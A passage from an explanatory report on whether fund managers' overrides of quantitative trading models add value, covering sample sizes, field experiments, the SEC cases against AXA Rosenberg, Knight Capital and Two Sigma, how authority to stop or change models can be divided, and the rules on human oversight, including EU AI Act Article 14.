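| Software company | Shares look expensive | 4% | −3% | −$90,000 |
| Pump maker | Factory demand looks weak | 2% | −1% | −$30,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **+$300,000** |

The vetoes gained an average of 2 percent, but without the supermarket chain, the other four lost a total of $150,000. A 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about −7 to +11 percent. If the vetoes had no value, each result could as easily have been a loss as a gain of the same size. Of the 32 possible combinations of gains and losses, 15 give a total of at least $300,000, so a manager with no skill would do this well almost half the time.

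A reader shouldn't dismiss the $450,000 as luck just because it is one result. Good reasons to override are rare and tend to have large effects, and the manager had cited the auditor's resignation in advance. The reader should check whether the shares fell because of the accounts or for some unrelated reason. If the accounts were to blame, the result is evidence for acting on an auditor's resignation, but not for trusting the manager's views on fuel prices or factory demand. The other four vetoes rested on opinions, and four results are too few to show whether those opinions are worth anything.

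It makes sense for a firm to split the results of its overrides by reason, manager and size, provided it chooses a few categories in advance. Testing more categories produces more false results, as does testing more parts of a model separately.

### How many overrides a firm needs

The number of independent overrides needed for a test is:

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *s* / *g*)²

Here *g* is the true average gain and *s* is the standard deviation of the results. As in the test of a model's Sharpe ratio, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842, which give a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. The table uses an *s* of 8 percent, about the standard deviation of the pump maker's company-specific return over five weeks.

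| True average gain | Overrides needed | Time at two a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 25 | 1 year |
| 2% | About 100 | 4 years |
| 1% | About 400 | 16 years |
| 0.5% | About 1,600 | 66 years |

Halving the gain quadruples the number, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of results.

A small sample can also exaggerate a real gain. With 25 overrides, the average gain has to be above about 2.6 percent to pass the test. If the true gain is 2 percent, every sample that passes will overstate it, and a firm that raises the manager's limits because of that figure will expect too much from later overrides.

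The table assumes that results are independent, which they aren't when positions overlap. Suppose the manager vetoes purchases in batches of five companies for the same reason, and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.3. Each result then adds less new information, so the firm needs 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times as many overrides, which raises the 100 to about 220.

Overlap in time is a bigger problem. If a manager renews a veto on one stock every week for a year and measures each result over 13 weeks, the log will have 52 entries. Neighbouring entries share 12 of their 13 weeks, so the 52 entries provide only about as much evidence as four independent results. The simplest remedy is to count overrides that share a reason and a period as one decision.

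### Choosing when to measure

A firm that chooses the measurement date after seeing the results can make worthless overrides look good. On any one date, an override with no effect is as likely to show a loss as a gain. But if the firm checks after 1, 4 and 16 weeks, the chance of a gain on at least one of those dates is about 77 percent. The firm should therefore judge the override mainly by its result on the end date recorded in the log. It can check other dates to learn how quickly the effect appeared, but not to decide whether the override worked.

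The fund's own trades can distort early results. Suppose a manager overrides the model by selling $20 million of a rarely traded share, and the sale pushes the price down by 2 percent. The fund sells at an average of 1 percent below the starting price and loses $200,000. The shadow portfolio still holds the shares, so it shows a loss of $400,000 that evening, and the override appears to have gained $200,000. If the price recovers over the next week, the shadow portfolio's loss disappears and the override has cost $200,000. The firm can wait until such effects have faded, or estimate what the price would have been without the sale.

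### Leaving some overrides unapplied

A shadow portfolio depends on assumptions about costs and prices. A firm can check those assumptions by choosing some proposed overrides at random and carrying out the model's orders instead. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, did this with discounts. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a bigger one.

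*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) described two experiments. The first covered about 33,000 products for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the managers' proposals that the company's software ranked lowest, based on expected profit margins. The researchers blocked a random selection of these without telling the managers. Blocking them cut revenue by 60 percent but raised profit by 237 percent. The profit increase probably looks so large because profits on these products were already low.

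The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products, regardless of the quality of the proposals. Among products with approved overrides, blocking the overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the better-ranked half lowered profit. Huelden and colleagues think managers know about fashion trends missing from the data, but do harm by setting the same discount in every country.

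*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) found a similar split at a car parts retailer. Overrides reduced profit overall, but merchants outperformed the software on products whose sales were still growing. Both experiments support splitting results by type before deciding whether to keep or ban overrides.

Random hold-outs are less essential for a fund than for a retailer. Zalando couldn't know how many boots it would have sold at a price it never charged, but anyone can look up how a share performed after a veto. Because those prices are available, a firm that uses a shadow portfolio also needs fewer overrides to measure their effect. It could detect a 2 percent gain with about 100 overrides. If it instead compared applied overrides with an equal number of unapplied ones, and results in both groups varied by 8 percent, it would need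 about 400 in total.

Hold-outs are still useful for checking trading costs and later trades. If the firm lets 100 vetoed orders through and the cost of each varies by about 1 percentage point, it will know the average cost to within about 0.1 points. It should never hold out corrections of wrong inputs, blocks on illegal trades or cuts meant to prevent forced sales. Overrides that share a reason should go into the same group. Unlike Zalando's category managers, fund managers will notice when a vetoed order goes through, and they might start proposing more overrides to make up for those they expect to lose.

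### Testing whether the manager knows something extra

A person can forecast worse than a model and still know something it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for this called ExpertTest:

1. Find pairs of cases that look the same in the data available to an algorithm.
2. Swap the expert's two decisions within each pair with a probability of one-half, and count the errors across all pairs.
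3. Repeat this many times.
4. Work out how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the data, swapping the decisions shouldn't matter on average. If the real decisions beat almost all the swapped versions, the expert probably used information that isn't in the data.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided correctly whether to admit a patient in 55 percent of cases, and a simple rule based on a standard risk score was right in 60 percent. The rule would have admitted 98 percent of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with 99 percent for the doctors. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Chance would produce such a result less than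 once in 1,000 times, so the doctors knew something the score left out.

A fund could pair each stock the manager vetoed with one the manager let through on the same day, from the same industry and with nearly the same forecast. Suppose the vetoed stock did worse in 27 of 40 independent pairs. If the manager knew nothing extra, the chance of 27 or more would be about 2 percent.

Matching on the forecast shows only that the manager knows something this model doesn't use. That information may already be in the fund's data, where a better model could find it. Matching on all the inputs would be stronger evidence of outside knowledge, but close matches are hard to find when a model has hundreds of inputs, and poor matches can produce false positives. Neither method shows that the information is worth more than the cost of trading on it.

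*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extended the idea to find where a person's judgment helps. Its method sorts cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than a constant. It then measures whether the person's predictions are related to the outcomes within each group, and gives them no weight where they aren't.

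They tried it on 500 chest X-rays, looking for collapsed lungs. Radiologists were no better than eight leading algorithms overall. But in the 148 cases where all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse, the radiologists did better than any of the algorithms. One radiologist cleared 43 percent of the patients in this group whose lungs hadn't collapsed, while identifying 84 percent of those whose lungs had.

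At a fund, the same analysis might show that a manager's views predict returns among small companies with similar forecasts but add nothing among large ones. Alur, Raghavan and Shah list stock prices among the outcomes their method suits because a forecast doesn't normally change them, but this isn't true for a fund large enough to move the price. The method also assumes that the relationships in the data stay stable, which is a bigger problem in markets than in X-rays.

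### Turning overrides into rules, or ending them

A firm should turn a successful override into a rule when the reason for the override recurs and can be measured. Suppose the manager has vetoed 12 purchases after an auditor resigned, with good results. Twelve cases are weak evidence, but company filings might contain 300 earlier resignations on which the firm could backtest a rule. If results have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average over 300 independent cases has a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the manager's 12. The firm should leave those 12 out of the backtest because the idea for the rule came from them.

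Frequent overrides can also mean that the model needs repair. *Input and Output Overrides*, a standard from the Central bank of the United Arab Emirates, tells banks to recalibrate or replace any model that people override often and by large amounts. This makes sense for a fund if the overrides improve results, but if they don't, the manager's habits may need to change instead.

Managers should keep making some kinds of successful override themselves because the facts behind them are too rare or too varied to capture in a rule. For example, a dealer might privately warn a manager that a bond has become impossible to sell.

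A firm shouldn't wait for proof of harm before it withdraws the right to override. Suppose 100 independent vetoes based on general opinions have an average result of −0.5 percent, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. That doesn't prove the vetoes do harm, and detecting a true loss of that size would take about 1,600 of them. But if the true average gain were 2 percent, an average this low would occur only about once in 1,000 times. The firm can reasonably stop these vetoes while still allowing those based on a specific fact that the model lacks. It can act much sooner if the manager fills in reasons afterward or keeps extending the overrides' end dates, because it doesn't need a statistical test to detect either.

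The manager can keep logging the vetoes he or she would have made. The firm can then compare those vetoes with how the shares performed, at almost no cost to the fund, and restore the right to veto if the manager's record improves.

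## Who may override, and what regulators require

A firm that lets people override its model also has to decide who may change the code, who may switch the model off and who must be told about a mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, which managed clients' money with models, and Knight Capital, a broker, for failures in their controls. All three settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

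### Three failures of control

AXA Rosenberg's model picked investments largely without human involvement. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model that produced some figures as decimals and others as percentages. The programmers who linked it to the optimiser didn't convert the figures to the same unit, so the optimiser would have treated an industry volatility of 0.05, meaning 5 percent, as 0.05 percent. It therefore gave almost no weight to the risks that shares have in common, and clients complained that they owned too much of some industries.

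An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). A senior official told staff to keep quiet and leave the error until the next version of the risk model. The SEC later identified the official (2011) as Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator. That October, a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By then, the investment committee had approved a change that fixed the error, although some members didn't know about the error. The chief executive found out in late November, and the firm told clients the following April, after the SEC had announced an inspection.

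The error cost 608 client portfolios about $217 million. That figure covers the whole period from 2007, so only part of it came from the delay. The firm repaid the money and paid a $25 million penalty, while Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The firm also agreed to pay $65 million to settle an investors' lawsuit. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion in 18 months, partly because clients left over the error. At a hypothetical fee of 0.3 percent, losing $41 billion of assets costs a firm about $123 million a year in fees.

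An independent check of the code in 2007 could have prevented this. In 2009, anyone who knew about the problem could have told the chief executive. The firm's policy required staff to report to senior management any control failure that cost $25,000 or more.

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 took 45 minutes. The firm was using new software to send customers' orders to the market, but a technician had not installed it on one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once activated the old code, so the eighth server started running the old code again. That code no longer tracked how much of an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

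Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million.

Several people at Knight Capital had a chance to stop its faulty trading system. A second technician could have checked the servers, but Knight didn't require that. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the open. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which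 made those servers run the old code too.

At Two Sigma, a large New York hedge fund firm, someone changed models without permission. The SEC found in January 2025 that employees had recognised by March 2019 that some models were vulnerable to such changes, but the firm didn't fix the weaknesses until August 2023. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and repaid clients $165 million.

In September 2025 the SEC brought a case against the employee, Jian Wu, and prosecutors filed criminal charges. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Wu allegedly passed the forecasts off as new and earned millions of dollars in extra pay.

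Copying a sound forecast can hurt a fund. If a firm gives three models equal weight and someone secretly changes one to copy another, the copied forecast gets two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third, and the fund takes larger positions on it than the firm intended. Managers at Two Sigma could have prevented this, without judging any forecasts, by limiting who could alter a live model.

### Dividing the authority

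These cases suggest making it easy to stop trading and hard to change a model or restart it. A fund could divide the powers like this:

| Action | Who may start it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Veto or shrink one trade | Portfolio manager | Nobody, within a set limit |
| Correct a wrong input | Any analyst | A colleague who checks the source |
| Cut the whole fund's risk | Portfolio manager | Chief investment officer and head of risk, above a set size |
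| Stop new orders and cancel open ones | Any trader, risk officer or engineer on duty | Nobody |
| Restart trading | Head of trading | Head of risk, after hearing what went wrong |
| Change code or settings | Researcher | An independent reviewer, and a different person who installs the change |
| Raise a limit | Portfolio manager | Head of risk |

Anyone on duty should be able to stop trading, because waiting can cost far more than a false alarm. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. A fund that stops for ten minutes without good reason usually loses little, unless it is in the middle of a large trade.

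Stopping a model can itself cause losses. Suppose a fund plans to buy $40 million of shares and short another $40 million, and someone stops trading after the purchases but before the short sales. If the market falls by 2 percent, the fund loses about $800,000 that the short sales would have offset. The firm should therefore decide in advance who may place a hedge by hand during a halt. Selling existing positions is a separate decision, because it cuts the fund's risk.

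Changing the model calls for more people than overriding it, because the effects last longer and are harder to see. The reviewer should compare the installed version with the approved one, since Knight's mistake was in the installation. Settings need the same protection as code, because one altered number can change thousands of orders. No one, including the firm's founder, should be able to install their own change alone. At AXA Rosenberg, only a small group led by Rosenberg had full access to the model.

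A firm with three employees can't separate all these roles, but it can still require a second person for every change to the code and ask its broker to enforce limits on order size.

Nobody should be able to forbid a colleague to report an error, because a firm that discourages complaints is less likely to hear about a hidden change to its model. The SEC made AXA Rosenberg maintain an anonymous reporting system and required its compliance chief to report serious breaches to the chief executive and the board immediately. Two Sigma's penalty also covered agreements that required departing staff to state that they had not complained to any government agency.

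### Telling clients

Clients should know before they invest whether people can override the model, for what reasons and within what limits. A fund that advertises a purely rule-based strategy and then lets its manager veto trades is selling something different from what it described. Clients don't need a notice about every veto, but a yearly summary of the override log would let them check whether the firm is following the strategy it described.

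Firms should investigate errors and tell clients about them quickly. AXA Rosenberg told clients that market volatility had caused their losses, and told one that its risk controls were working when they were disabled. After its chief executive learned of the error, the firm took about a month to start an internal investigation and didn't tell clients about the error until the investigation had finished. It could have told them at once that it had found and fixed an error, and given the size of the losses later.

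US money managers disclose little about who controls their AI. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) finds that of 75 large US managers that mention using AI in their SEC filings, only 24 report a formal policy for governing it. Some of the other 51 may have a policy they don't mention.

### Limits in software and limits that people apply

Knight relied on people to enforce a limit that could have contained its losses. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in about a second. The software didn't block further orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor sounded an alarm. Someone had to watch the screen, remember the limit and find a way to stop the system. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures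 wrong.

A software limit would have taken effect before anyone could have read the screen. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it was capable of building such a limit.

However, software catches only the problems its designers anticipated. Knight's system limited the prices at which it would trade, but that check didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. Software can also block sound trades. Suppose a $1 billion fund usually trades $30 million a day and its software caps daily trading at $100 million. If a client withdraws $150 million, the fund has to sell more than the cap allows, and someone needs the authority to let the orders through.

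Limits on orders would not have caught AXA Rosenberg's error, because each order could look normal while the portfolio drifted towards a few industries. A separate program could have added up the holdings in each industry and compared them with the benchmark. It shouldn't use the fund's own risk model, or the same mistake could affect both the portfolio and the check. At Two Sigma, the useful control would have been an access restriction that made the database reject any change a reviewer hadn't approved.

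Software is well suited to enforcing limits that a firm can state as a number and that need an instant response, such as a maximum order or position size. People are better at asking why the numbers look odd. An employee found AXA Rosenberg's error after noticing strange results in a comparison of two risk models, and a London team investigating client complaints was close to finding it too. Both needed someone with the authority to act on what they found.

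### Which rules apply to a fund manager

Most of the detailed rules on controlling trading models cover brokers and banks. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Effect on a fund manager |
|---|---|---|
| US Investment Advisers Act | Investment advisers, including most fund managers | Applies directly |
| US market access rule | Brokers and dealers with direct access to markets | The broker's limits can block the fund's orders |
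| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms that trade by algorithm, and other direct members of trading venues | Depends on the manager's licence and how it trades |
| US model risk guidance | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | None directly |
| UK model risk principles | Banks and some large investment firms that use their own models to set capital | None directly |
| IOSCO reports on AI | National regulators, as guidance | None until a regulator adopts them |
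| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | Probably none for choosing investments |

In the United States, the Advisers Act requires advisers to act in their clients' best interests and to disclose all important facts fully and fairly. It was the basis for most of the charges against AXA Rosenberg. A rule under the Act also requires registered advisers to have written policies designed to prevent violations, and the SEC can punish an adviser for inadequate policies even if it has broken no other rule. Neither the Act nor the rule specifies who may veto a trade or requires a stop button, but a firm whose clients depend on a model would find it hard to defend having no controls on changes to the model's code.

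The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule. In its first case under the rule, the SEC found Knight Capital's certification inadequate because the chief executive had confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

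In the European Union, Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls and to test and monitor their systems. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets the detailed standards, including that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. This ability, often called a kill function, doesn't undo completed trades. At Knight, it would have stopped the positions from growing but left the firm with those it already had.

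Under the same standards, a firm may override its software's block on an order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk staff must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Once a strategy has repeated itself a preset number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

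A manager with an investment-firm licence must follow these rules if its own algorithms set details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. A manager licensed only to run funds is generally exempt unless it is a direct member of a trading venue. Most such managers trade through brokers, which must apply their own controls. Britain kept its own version of these rules when it left the EU.

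**Model risk guidance for banks.** On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7, which many articles still cite as the American standard for managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize banks just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

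The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance therefore offers little help to a fund that lets AI agents propose trades, even if the fund chooses to follow it.

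The guidance's most useful idea for a fund is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error had the expertise but not the influence. The guidance also accepts overlays as one response when a model stops working as expected, along with adjusting or rebuilding the model.

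In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for banks, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The regulator treats human changes to a model's output as a way of managing the model's weaknesses, and expects banks to document, review and approve those changes. A fund manager could take the same approach to its overrides.

**IOSCO.** The International Organization of Securities Commissions brings together the world's securities regulators but can't make law. Its 2021 guidance, which covers asset managers, recommends that firms give senior managers responsibility for AI and name a suitably senior person to approve each system's first use and any major update. A 2025 report extended IOSCO's work to generative AI and agents. Aldridge and Krawciw complain that both reports identify gaps in governance without setting out controls a firm could put in place.

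### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
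- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing investments for a fund, such as deciding whether to buy the pump maker's shares. The financial uses on the list are judging people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so a firm with an unusual product should check the final version.

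A fund management firm could still come under Article 14 because the list of high-risk systems includes AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance. If the firm used AI to score its portfolio managers' overrides and based promotions or dismissals on the scores, that system might be high-risk even though the trading model isn't.

The requirements for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). So in December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind even a lender whose AI decides who gets a loan.

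### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, objects to laws that rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart.

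Green thinks requiring human oversight can be worse than having no such policy, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to use and shifts blame from those who bought or built the system to the employee who has to check it. He would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both before it goes ahead.

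The enforcement cases give his argument some support. AXA Rosenberg told clients that its investment committee reviewed and approved changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. At Knight, senior staff watched the positions grow. Both firms had nominal human oversight, and at AXA Rosenberg it falsely reassured clients.

Defenders of required oversight can reply that someone must be answerable for a system and able to stop it. The SEC could ban Rosenberg from the industry, a penalty it can't impose on a program. If no law requires a named person to be in charge, a firm can blame the model, the model's supplier or the market. Firms also need a person to handle failures that nobody foresaw, because no software limit will exist for them.

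The two sides disagree less about stopping a system than about correcting its decisions. To correct a forecast, a person has to know something that isn't in the model. Stopping a system that has sent thousands of duplicate orders takes no forecasting skill. Green's evidence therefore weakens the case for making a manager approve every trade more than the case for making sure someone can halt trading. He was also writing about governments, whose mistakes can deprive people of their freedom or income, whereas a fund's clients can usually take their money elsewhere if they know what is going on.

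Holding someone accountable is fair only if they had real control. Rosenberg could have fixed the error and chose not to. A reviewer who has to approve 500 orders in an hour gets about seven seconds for each one. If that reviewer misses a faulty order, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job that way, and punishing the reviewer would do little to prevent the next miss.

A firm can easily apply Green's demand for evidence to a fund's stop button. It can run an unannounced drill on a copy of its trading system and measure the time from the first alert until orders stop. If that takes four minutes, a failure like Knight's would cost about $41 million before anyone stopped it, and the firm would know it needs an automatic limit as well.
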